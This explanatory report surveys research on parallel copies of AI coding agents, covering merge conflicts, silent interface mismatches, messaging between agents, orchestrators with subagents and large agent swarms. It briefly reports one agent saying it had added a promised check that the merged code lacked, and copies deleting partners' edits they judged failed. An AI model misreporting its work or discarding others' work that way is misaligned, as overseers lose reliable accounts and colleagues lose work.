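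A second group of tasks came from Django's history. The researchers took 685 merged GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) and formed 4,262 pairs that had edited at least one of the same files. They kept 417 pairs in which both human patches applied to the same starting version and merged cleanly. Each pull request's tests also had to fail on that version and pass once its patch was applied. Agents then wrote their own patches for the two tasks in each pair separately.

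Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and it involved a single test. GPT-5.5 showed none in 72 runs on the most closely linked pairs.

This result is reassuring about these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about parallel work in general. The benchmark took its task descriptions and tests from merged pull requests, which their authors and reviewers may already have made compatible with other recent changes. Tests written for one pull request also might not check how it interacts with another.

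Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *BulkPR-Bench* that a repository's history can't show what would have happened if maintainers had merged a different combination of pull requests. So they wrote 581 new pull requests for 18 real repositories and deliberately made some of them interact. A combination can pass the public tests and still fail hidden checks. Because the researchers designed the interactions, the benchmark can't show how common such combinations are.

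For the third group of tasks, Xia and colleagues applied their scripted changes to 12 existing Django helpers. One, "phone2numeric", converts the letters in a phone number to digits. GPT-5.5 had to write a function that removes spaces and hyphens from a number and then calls this helper. Meanwhile, the script renamed the helper "phone_to_numeric". The new function passed its tests alone and merged cleanly, but the combined code failed because it called the old name. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs and affected all 12 helpers.

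With an ideal message about the change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded, including all 36 in which the return type had changed. When the script had added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, which belonged to the other worker, and caused a textual conflict even though it had complete information. Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, which implies that Git reported a conflict in about 12 of the 19 unsuccessful runs.

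The controlled tasks measure what happens when an agent's correct information goes stale. They don't show how often two copies would make incompatible choices of their own, because a script made every choice on one side. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, agents wrote both halves, and about half of the failures were mismatches that appeared after a clean merge.

The message was also better than a real one would be, because the researchers generated it from the script after the change was complete, so it was accurate and covered everything that mattered. A copy doing the task would have to recognise that its change affects another copy's work, and describe the change while the code might still change.

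### How often clean merges break in human projects

Human projects give some idea of how common these failures are outside constructed tasks. Several groups of researchers have checked whether the combined code from old merges worked. Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) checked three projects in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, and Muylaert and De Roover checked 348 in *Prevalence of Botched Code Integrations*. Schesch and colleagues and da Silva and colleagues each studied a large set of Java projects.

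| Study | Merges examined | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Brun and colleagues | 1,428 clean merges in three projects | 9.3% failed to build or failed a test |
| Muylaert and De Roover | Merges of two passing branches in 348 projects | 2.3% failed to build or failed a test in the median project |
| Schesch and colleagues | About 2,900 merges of two passing branches in Java projects, without an unresolved conflict | 5.4% failed to build or failed a test |
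| da Silva and colleagues | 57,065 merges in 451 Java projects | 0.1% had a build conflict |

The rate of 9.3% is probably too high for this purpose, because Brun and colleagues didn't establish that both branches had worked before the merge. The rate also varied by project, from about 5% for Git to 34% for the programming language Perl. Of the 399 conflicts they found in the three projects, 133 appeared only when they built or tested the merged code, so a textual check would have missed them.

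The figures from Muylaert and De Roover and from Schesch and colleagues are better comparisons for STALE because both studies required the two branches to pass their tests on their own. A quarter of Muylaert and De Roover's projects had failure rates of 5.8% or more. The 5.4% from Schesch and colleagues may include a few merges in which Git reported a conflict elsewhere, which would make the rate for clean merges slightly lower. But the tests in a sample of 100 projects ran only 53% of the code on average, so they must have missed some faulty merges.

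The very low rate that da Silva and colleagues report counts only build failures that reached a public repository. They suggest that developers fix most build conflicts on their own machines before publishing their code. If so, public history understates the problem for human projects as well, which supports the caution about STALE's historical tasks.

In *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (2019), Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues at Uber measured how often changes conflicted when they were waiting to enter the company's mobile app repositories at the same time and touched the same logical parts. They counted a conflict when the newest change worked by itself and the earlier changes worked without it, but all of them together broke the build or its tests. The probability of a conflict was about 5% with two such changes and 40% with 16. This is a steep increase, though smaller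 than it would be if each of the 15 earlier changes had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with the newest one, which would give a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

Delay raised the risk too. Changes that were one to ten hours behind the shared code had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking it.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also describe a failure at Uber. Shortly before the launch of a new version of its app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests individually, but together they made the app perform much worse, and engineers spent hours finding the ones responsible. Testing changes in pairs doesn't always catch such a problem. Suppose a request must finish within one second, and each of three copies adds a step that takes 0.4 seconds. Any two steps take 0.8 seconds and pass, but all three take 1.2 seconds and fail. STALE's experiments use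 only pairs.

Mismatches become routine when two versions of a program develop separately for a long time. Microsoft's Edge browser builds on Google's Chromium, and its developers regularly merge in Chromium's changes. *Can Pre-trained Language Models be Used to Resolve Textual and Semantic Merge Conflicts?* (2021) reports that every day in Edge's development, some clean merges break the build, fail tests or cause misbehavior. Da Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted 398 build conflicts in Edge in three months, or more than four a day.

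None of these rates applies directly to copies of a model. Developers on an established project can discuss their plans, and many of their changes have little to do with each other. An orchestrator splits one job into pieces that must fit together, and its subagents often have only minutes to finish them and no contact with each other. On the other hand, copies share habits that separate developers do not.

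Agents already often work in parallel in public repositories. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4% of agents' pull requests are open at the same time as others. When the researchers merged a sample of overlapping pairs, they found textual conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. The lower rate for same-product pairs might seem to show that copies of one agent fit together better.

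Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, show that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample deliberately included extra pairs from different products and some repositories have more conflicts than others. In the 60 repositories that had both kinds of pair, the rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

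Both papers counted only conflicts that Git reports, and neither tested whether code that merged cleanly worked, so the rate of silent inconsistency in agents' everyday work is still unknown. Xia and colleagues say that measuring it would require records of agents working in parallel from the same starting version, including each patch as it was before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

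## How much is lost when two copies divide interlocking work, and does talking help?

To measure how much dividing a job hurts performance, researchers have built tasks with interlocking parts and compared pairs of copies that split each task with a single copy that does all of it. On the two main benchmarks of this kind, CooperBench and ParallACT, most pairs did much worse than the single copy. Letting the copies message each other made up only a little of the difference, unless each copy also received its partner's instructions.

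### The loss on CooperBench

Each of CooperBench's 652 tasks combines two new features for one of 12 open-source projects. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the researchers chose the tasks for their potential to conflict, so the results don't predict how often two copies would clash on ordinary work.

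The grader tries up to three ways of merging each pair's work, starting with an ordinary Git merge. If the merged program fails the tests, the grader keeps both agents' lines wherever their edits overlap and tests again. If that fails too, it uses a small language model trained to clean up the overlaps.

GPT-5 completed 315 of the 652 tasks (48%) when one agent was given both features, and 183 (28%) when two agents were given one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 (47%) with one agent and 168 (26%) with two.

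Khatua and colleagues first put the average loss at 30%, while Stanford HAI reports that the best agents lose nearly half their capability. The counts fit the larger figure better, since GPT-5 lost 42% of its solo successes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 45%. Averaged over the five models in the study, the loss was 43% of solo successes, or 15 percentage points. A later version of their abstract gives the loss as "at least 30%", which the counts support.

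The loss comes from poor coordination rather than weak coding ability. Khatua and colleagues looked separately at tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone, and the best models still failed about half of these as pairs. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents, so the tasks can be divided successfully.

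In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The two-agent rate is far above the rate for the whole benchmark, so these tasks were unusually easy for pairs.

Some of the fall would happen without any coordination problem, because each extra agent presumably brings another feature that has to work. If two agents succeed together 68.6% of the time and their successes are independent, each succeeds about 83% of the time. Three such agents would all succeed 57% of the time, and four would 47% of the time. The measured rates fell faster than that, but more slowly than they would if every pair of agents were a separate risk. Three agents form three pairs and four form six, so the rates would then be 0.686³, or 32%, and 0.686⁶, or 10%.

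Newer models seem to lose much less. *Relic* (2026) reports that a single GPT-5.5 agent solved 55.5% of the same 652 tasks, while a pair of equals solved 50.5%. That is a relative drop of 9%, compared with 42% for GPT-5. A team in which one agent led the other did better than the single agent, solving 61.8%. The newer pairs apparently also had Git to coordinate with, so the better model may not explain all of the improvement.

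*Relic* also excludes 183 of the 652 tasks as invalid under its final rules. On the remaining 469, the rates were 66.3% for one agent, 59.1% for the pair and 74.4% for the led team. The invalid tasks lowered all the scores but did not create the gap between the single agent and the pair.

### Why messages reduced conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the message tool. For GPT-5, messages raised the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary Git merge from 13.9% to 20.4%. But when the grader also tried keeping both agents' lines, the rates were 26.7% without messages and 26.6% with them. After the last merging step, the five models averaged 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which mostly helped them avoid overlaps that a mechanical rule could repair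 afterwards.

The messages helped with overlaps because they were largely about where to edit. In one task, two agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. The function groups a list by some property, such as users by city. One agent was adding an option to put "CA" and "ca" in separate groups, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both had to edit the line of code that lists the function's inputs.

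The agents exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words and settled which lines each would edit. The new case option should have been off by default, to match an existing sorting function. The agent responsible for it mentioned this once. The other agent, hoping to avoid a merge conflict, added both options and reported that the case option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues argue that one message giving the exact default would have prevented the failure.

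The instructions may have encouraged the emphasis on location. Khatua and colleagues told the agents that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should give exact file paths and line numbers, but gave them much less guidance on making the features work together. They had added the line-number rule because earlier agents sent vague messages and overlapped. They report that changing the prompt helped only marginally, but the experiment still can't show whether these models neglect shared behaviour by themselves or because the prompt directed their attention elsewhere.

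Pairs whose first message contained a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Messages in the conflict-free runs also contained more plans per question and more line numbers. Agents weren't assigned to plan, so easier tasks might have led to both more planning and fewer conflicts. But the difference held in seven of eight difficulty bands, which makes this explanation less likely. Fewer conflicts didn't lead to more successes overall, so early planning may not improve the finished program.

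To find out what went wrong, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- Expectation (42%): an agent explains what it is doing, but its partner carries on as if that work did not exist.
- Commitment (32%): an agent doesn't do what it promised. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code had no such check.
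- Communication (26%): the needed information never gets across. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply.

In about three-quarters of these runs, the failure came after an agent had stated a plan or made a promise. The classification involves judgement, and 50 runs are too few for precise shares. A partner in a separate environment can't check whether a promised change exists. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training models to distrust claims they can't verify makes them worse at relying on a partner's reports, but this is a hypothesis.

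### ParallACT's two kinds of task

Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT to study agents that serve different developers. It has 155 tasks from 11 projects, each with two requirements.

In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requirements change the same code. For example, Ansible, a tool for managing computers, has a function that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. One developer wants it to reject the words "True", "False" and "None", as well as names with letters outside the basic English alphabet. The other wants an option to accept names joined by dots, such as "foo.bar". The first agent rewrote the body of the function, while the second added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but the edits overlapped and no automatic way of combining them worked. A programmer who knows both requests can satisfy them with one short function.

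In the 70 complementary tasks, the two pieces have to fit together at an interface. For example, Vuls, a program that looks up known security flaws, needs standard names for a device's hardware and software. One agent has to make Vuls recognise a type of network switch and produce the hardware name. The other has to make it read that name and choose the right software names. Vuls needs both changes to handle the switch.

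Mediratta and colleagues wrote 27 of the tasks by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the rest from these examples. They checked each task by running reference solutions, which the agents never saw:

- For a contradictory task, the original code must fail both sets of tests, and each reference solution must pass its own. The two solutions must fail the combined tests, whether someone applies one after the other or merges them with Git. A single solution written for both requirements must pass.
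- For a complementary task, each reference solution must fail a joint test alone, and the two together must pass it.

These checks exclude impossible tasks and tasks that need no coordination. They also make the benchmark deliberately unrepresentative. Mediratta and colleagues say it measures how agents handle collisions, not how often collisions occur.

### What happened to pairs of Claude Opus 4.8

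The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The costs below are based on how much text the agents read and wrote, weighted roughly by price, with the single copy's cost set to 1.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Complementary: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
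| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 77% | 1.58 | 1.18 |
| Two copies, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Parallel, synchronising at set points | 22% | 71% | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messaging with the partner's requirement supplied | 56% | 83% | 2.74 | 1.31 |

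When two copies worked in parallel without knowing of each other, the number of contradictory tasks solved fell from 31 to 8, and the number of complementary tasks solved fell from 30 to 20. The copies can succeed on a complementary task if each happens to choose the interface the other expects, and the existing code and the model's shared habits presumably make this more likely. Compatible habits are not enough on a contradictory task, because someone has to write code that combines both changes.

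The differences between unaware, aware, messaging and synchronising copies are mostly too small to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. In the messaging and synchronising rows, both copies could add messages to a shared file. When each copy instead had its own inbox and synchronised at set points, success reached 32% and 77%. The improvement over unaware copies was statistically significant only for the contradictory tasks, where this setup cost 2.23 times as much as the single copy.

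On the contradictory tasks, the loss from dividing the work appeared when the two halves were combined. In the unaware condition, the first agent's code passed its own tests in 68% of tasks, the second agent's did in 92%, and at least one of the two passed in 98%. Both halves therefore passed alone in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62% of tasks, the same as the single copy's success rate. If every such pair had also worked when combined, dividing the work would not have lowered the success rate, but the combined code worked in only 16% of tasks.

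Letting each agent run the hidden tests for its own requirement didn't solve this. Each agent's half passed 98% of the time, but joint success on the contradictory tasks rose only to 38%. A single copy with both sets of tests reached 98%.

The pattern also appeared with other models. Mediratta and colleagues ran three open-weight models, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next, each in both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. Over all 155 tasks and six combinations of model and tool, average success fell from 60% for one copy to 19% for unaware pairs on contradictory tasks, and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. Awareness made no difference on the contradictory tasks. Success on those tasks rose to 24% with free messaging and 27% with synchronising, a small gain but statistically clear once the researchers pooled the results.

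### Taking turns and using an orchestrator

Two Opus copies that worked one after the other did far better on the contradictory tasks than two parallel copies, using about the same amount of text. The second copy could read the first one's code instead of guessing at it. Working in sequence takes longer because the second copy has to wait. With the open-weight models, copies that took turns matched the single copy on contradictory tasks, at 60%.

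When copies take turns, the second may undo the first one's work. In 23% of handovers on the contradictory tasks, the next copy removed at least half the lines the previous copy had added. Joint success was 26% in runs where this happened and 55% in the others. Giving the copies two turns each didn't significantly improve success, but it raised the cost to 1.88 times that of the single copy on contradictory tasks and 1.49 times on complementary ones.

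A record of earlier edits doubled the share of such handovers from 15% to 30%, although the researchers had expected it to make copies more careful with each other's work. A possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that a copy that sees another agent's name on an edit often compares the edit with its own requirement, judges it a failed attempt and replaces it. Without the record, a copy sometimes treats the same lines as existing behaviour and builds on them.

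The orchestrator setup is the closest match to a job that one user divides among subagents. With Opus, its success rates weren't significantly below those of the single copy. But the orchestrator had both requirements, and its instructions let it run subagents one after the other, so the result doesn't show that parallel subagents would have done as well. The open-weight models lost more with an orchestrator. They scored 46% on contradictory tasks and 59% on complementary ones, both about 13 points below the single copy.

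Unlike most subagents, an unaware pair in ParallACT also works without anyone having read both requirements and divided the work sensibly. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* reports higher final scores for Claude Opus 5.5 with subagents than without them on some longer jobs. The drop from 62% to 16% shows what can happen when separate users' requests conflict and nobody plans for it, and it shouldn't be used to estimate the loss in an ordinary divided job.

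### Loud failures and silent ones

In the parallel runs with Opus, both halves passed their own tests in 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks. Of those failures, 98% produced a merge conflict, which is easy to notice because Git reports it.

Most failures on the complementary tasks were silent, and 53% came from interface mismatches after a clean merge. The sharp contrast with the contradictory tasks is partly due to how the researchers built them. Contradictory requirements call for changes to the same code, so overlapping edits are likely, while the reference solutions to the complementary task from Vuls edit different lines.

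Silent failures can also follow a conversation that seems to have gone well. In a CooperBench task, two agents were each adding a step to a program that loads images, one to rotate an image according to the camera's orientation data and the other to crop it. The agents agreed to rotate first, and both expected no conflict. Git merged the code cleanly, but the rotation step was missing from the result. A test exposed the mistake because an image came out 640 pixels wide and 480 high instead of the reverse.

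Automatic merging can recover some of the visible failures. Mediratta and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three methods worked: applying both sets of edits directly, merging them with Git, or having a small model resolve the conflicts. Unaware Opus pairs had success rates of 10%, 14% and 16% on contradictory tasks, and 51%, 54% and 54% on complementary tasks. The small model helped the open-weight pairs more, raising their average on contradictory tasks from 9% with Git to 19%.

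Even with this help, the best parallel arrangement of open-weight copies that couldn't see the partner's requirement averaged 28% on contradictory tasks, compared with 60% for copies that took turns. But the merging model, taken from CooperBench, has only half a billion weights. CooperBench's researchers trained it for minor cleanup, and it sees only the conflicting lines and a few lines around them. A capable agent with both requirements and the whole repository might repair far more, so these results don't establish how much a better merge could recover.

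Merging both sides' lines automatically also removes Git's warning, so a conflict can go unnoticed if nobody tests the combined program.

### Missing information or failure to act on it?

In ParallACT's last condition, each copy also receives its partner's full requirement, and the results help to explain the loss. On contradictory tasks, this raised the success rate of Opus pairs with free messaging from 20% to 56%. The single copy was only six percentage points ahead, a difference of three tasks out of 50 that could easily be chance. On complementary tasks, the partner's requirement raised success from 63% to 83%, three points below the single copy.

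Two copies that know both requirements can do almost as well as one, so nearly all the loss seems to come from missing information. But the copies with ordinary messaging could have asked each other for the requirements. In 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks and 76% of those about complementary tasks, they discussed the code or interface where their work met. They reached a definite agreement in 59% and 74%, respectively.

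The messages often came too late to matter. About a third were never read, and only 21% to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. The copies usually sent a message before they started editing but checked for replies mainly at the beginning and end of their work. The tool may be partly responsible, because it showed new messages only when a copy ran a command. However, messages in CooperBench appeared automatically, and the older models tested there still gained nothing from them.

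Agreeing on a design wasn't always enough either. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with a definite agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded. In some runs, both copies wrote the agreed design into the same function, but with different variable names or line order. In others, each copy left the merging to the other. The copies also needed to agree on who would edit the shared code.

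When copies knew their partner's requirement, they assigned the disputed code to one copy in 85% of their conversations about contradictory tasks, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. This gap may exaggerate the benefit of assigning an owner, since tasks that are easy to divide may also be easier to solve.

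In 15% of the runs, one copy did both tasks and the other withdrew, so part of the recovery came from no longer dividing the work. The contradictory tasks also cost 2.74 times as much in this condition as with a single copy, which makes this setup hard to recommend when one copy could receive both requirements.

The condition separates missing information from failure to act less cleanly than its results suggest, because Mediratta and colleagues also changed the rest of the prompt. The new prompt told the copies that their changes would be merged, that both requirements had to hold afterwards, and that they should solve the tasks jointly. The copies could also wait up to 90 seconds for a message. In the ordinary messaging condition, they learned only that another agent was working on "a related requirement" and that they should share their plans and assumptions. A better test would supply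 the partner's requirement and change nothing else, and another would supply it without a message tool.

The results do indicate that Opus 4.8 can act on the information when it arrives at the start along with a clear joint goal. Agents in STALE's synthetic tasks also received accurate notices before they began, and these nearly eliminated interference. The open-weight models had more trouble. Supplying the requirement, so that both copies had the full instructions, raised their average on contradictory tasks from 24% to 48%, but this was still 12 points below the single copy, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

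### When only one copy knows the decisive fact

In coding tasks, it is difficult to separate poor communication from problems with editing and merging, so Anthropic tested communication without code, using what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents discussed two options, for example in a hiring or investment decision, and then voted. The facts that all the agents shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that should have changed the group's decision.

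Suppose four agents all know the same two strengths of one job candidate, Ana, and each also knows a different strength of another candidate, Ben. Each agent knows two strengths for Ana and one for Ben. Together, they know two for Ana and four for Ben, so the group should choose Ben if the strengths are equally important. It will choose him only if the agents mention the facts that only they know and take each other's seriously.

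A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. When groups of agents voted, most agents in the group chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials for Claude Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% of 400 trials for each of the other models. If a tied vote counts as a failure, four agents tossing coins would succeed about 31% of the time. Most models therefore gained little or nothing from having all the facts somewhere in the group.

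These agents had no overlapping edits to avoid and no files to merge, so problems with sharing code can't fully explain why copies struggle to pool what they know. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that stronger models can do much better, though its groups still did worse than one agent with all the facts.

The same problem could arise when an orchestrator asks several subagents for recommendations. If each subagent returns only its conclusion, the orchestrator may receive four recommendations for Ana and none of the separate facts in favour of Ben. The agreement would look like strong evidence, although all four rest on the same two facts.

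## What happens in long projects with many copies?

The paired experiments mostly used short tasks. In a long project, an orchestrator may direct dozens of subagents for an hour or more. It may fix their mismatches before anyone grades the result. It may also run out of time, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the copies' assumptions clashed.

### The same tasks with and without subagents

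Li and colleagues gave 354 programming tasks to three products: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K3. Each product attempted every task twice, once with subagents allowed and once with them switched off, for a total of 2,124 runs. The model, prompt and time limit were the same both times.

A hundred of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes one known problem in an existing project. The rest were longer. In RepoZero, the agent rewrites Python or C code in another language, and in NL2Repo, it builds a whole package from a written description. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program, and in LoopsBench, it works through a series of dependent stages of one project. The table shows the share of tasks fully solved, first without subagents and then with them.

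| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

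On NL2Repo, Codex went from solving 9 tasks to 15 when it could use subagents, while Kimi Code went from 15 to 12. Each product ran each task only once per setting, so Kimi Code's drop of three could be chance. Across all 354 tasks, Claude Code solved 42 fewer with subagents and Kimi Code 19 fewer, both statistically significant losses. Codex solved 8 more, which could be chance.

Subagents did better on the benchmarks with larger projects. Averaged over the three products, using them lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on RepoZero, barely changed it on NL2Repo, and raised it by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. Average project size increases in the same order. Four benchmarks that differ in many other ways can't establish a rule, but larger projects may contain more work that can be done separately, which would explain the pattern.

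Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as runs without them, depending on the product. Codex used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with subagents and 7.7 million without. The average run also took longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

### How many of the failures were drift?

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read the records of all 1,062 runs that allowed subagents and compared each with the matching run without them. They found coordination problems in 650 runs and labelled 804 instances. These are the patterns closest to assumption drift, along with the commonest other ones:

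| Pattern | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent's brief left out a requirement | 23 | 2.9% |
| Subagents built connected pieces without an agreed interface | 5 | 0.6% |
| A handoff lost information | 1 | 0.1% |
| Copies wrote to the same or related files without coordination | 213 | 26.5% |
| Copies disturbed each other's shared environment | 54 | 6.7% |
| Launching too many subagents used up the budget | 154 | 19.2% |
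| Subagents stopped before finishing | 128 | 15.9% |

The first three patterns are plainly drift and together make up 29 instances, or 3.6%. One of the five missing interfaces occurred when Kimi Code rebuilt python-fsutil, a library for working with files. The orchestrator assigned the code to some subagents and the tests to others without giving them a complete description of the functions they would share. That led to the clash between numeric and text file permissions, and other tests called functions with inputs the code didn't accept. The first test run on the combined library produced nine failures, which the orchestrator had to reconcile.

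A written interface contract would have settled these details in advance. The tests exposed the mismatch only because the copy that wrote them had made different choices from the copies that wrote the code.

Some of the uncoordinated writes also involve drift, because they leave another copy with outdated beliefs about a file. But many overwrites destroy work even when no copy made a wrong assumption about it. Counting every uncoordinated write and every disturbed environment as drift would raise the share from 3.6% to 37%, which is surely too high.

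In one case, copies with the same habit disturbed their shared environment. While Claude Code was rebuilding a program called clog-cli, two subagents each chose the temporary folder "/tmp/t1" for test files, and each deleted and recreated it for its own use. The subagent working on Markdown output set up its files first, then the one working on JSON output replaced them, and the Markdown subagent carried on with the wrong files.

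Timeouts and waiting lowered scores without any disagreement between copies. In the run that divided the seqtk program among 20 subagents, the orchestrator gave them two hours, although the whole task had a 40-minute limit. Two subagents reported back in time, and the deadline cut off the other 18. The orchestrator never began its planned integration. Its program passed 92 of 440 tests and lacked some commands, including the basic one for converting sequences.

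That run ended before integration, so nobody can tell whether the 20 subagents' commands would have worked together. The counts may therefore understate the drift. They would also miss any mismatch that neither the agents nor the official tests exposed. But drift didn't always do damage. In the run where the orchestrator left the export list out of a brief, the finished package still passed every official test.

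The low share contrasts with ParallACT, where interface mismatches caused 53% of the failures on complementary tasks. But those tasks all needed a shared interface, and no planner had divided the work. In the study by Li and colleagues, the orchestrator had read the whole task, often wrote the shared code first, and could repair the combined program. The percentages also measure different things, since ParallACT's is a share of failed tasks and the one from Li and colleagues is a share of all problems, including harmless ones.

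Subagents were most useful when the orchestrator used their results. When Kimi Code rebuilt justext, a library that extracts the main text from web pages, the orchestrator wrote the central algorithm itself, so one copy made all the choices in the most closely connected part of the program. It left the supporting files and checks to eight subagents. The run passed all its tests in 468 seconds, compared with 734 seconds without subagents.

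### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic tested larger groups on an open-ended project. Groups of 10 to 80 agents, all running the same model, had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a repository. Some groups could organise themselves as they liked, some received a list of roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. How the groups were organised made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, and their interfaces were confusing.

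The researchers measured the share of the agents' proposed changes that the group had merged by the end. This share fell as the groups grew, most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of what they proposed.

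A second measure, code sharing, shows how the newer models did this. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score is the average across its files, weighted by the proportion of each file it wrote. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never touches anyone else's files scores zero.

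Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes but shared very little code. They avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 copies both merged a high share of their changes and shared a relatively large amount of code.

Copies that keep to separate files avoid overlapping edits, but their work can still be inconsistent in ways that go unnoticed. Neither of Anthropic's measures would detect these inconsistencies, because a merged change counts as a success whether or not it works with the rest of the game. The games' poor quality isn't clear evidence of them either, since Anthropic attributes it partly to the models' poor taste. Sonnet 5's result is therefore evidence that its copies work together better on shared files, but not that their work has fewer hidden inconsistencies.

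Working in a large group is easier when the members don't depend on each other. In another experiment, 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. If one agent misses a flaw, the others' findings are still valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the folders where the separate agents had been told to look. Inside those folders, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

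### Sixteen Claudes and one compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, a first-hand account from February 2026, describes a project whose work could be divided at first but later hit a shared bottleneck. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The finished compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

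The copies had no orchestrator and couldn't send each other messages. Each copy claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, worked on its own clone of the repository, merged in the others' changes and uploaded the result. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the copies could usually resolve them.

At first, the compiler failed many separate tests, and each copy picked a different one. This kind of work leaves little room for drift. The rules of the C language already determined most of what the small test programs should do, so the copies didn't have to agree on it. They did have to make choices about the compiler's internal design, but new sessions started from code that already contained earlier choices. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy moved on to a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

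The Linux kernel was different because building it is a single large task. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen copies made no more progress than one would have. Carlini reports that a copy usually chose the "next most obvious" problem, and copies of one model facing the same failure will tend to find the same problem obvious.

Carlini solved this by splitting the one task back into many. GCC, an established compiler, built a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files, and Claude's compiler built the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had built. If it failed, a copy could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the cause. Different copies could then fix different bugs in different files. Some files caused failures only in combination with another file, so the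 search had to cover pairs as well.

New features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests. The copies also kept rewriting functions that already existed, so one copy had the job of merging duplicates. Carlini reports no comparison with a single copy given the same budget, so his account shows that parallel copies can complete such a project, but not how much they gained or lost by dividing it.

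Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried even larger groups. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that agents of equal rank avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. Hundreds of workers spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code with few conflicts. Lin says this structure solved most of the coordination problems but gives no rate of mismatches after merging.

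### The claim that errors multiply 17 times

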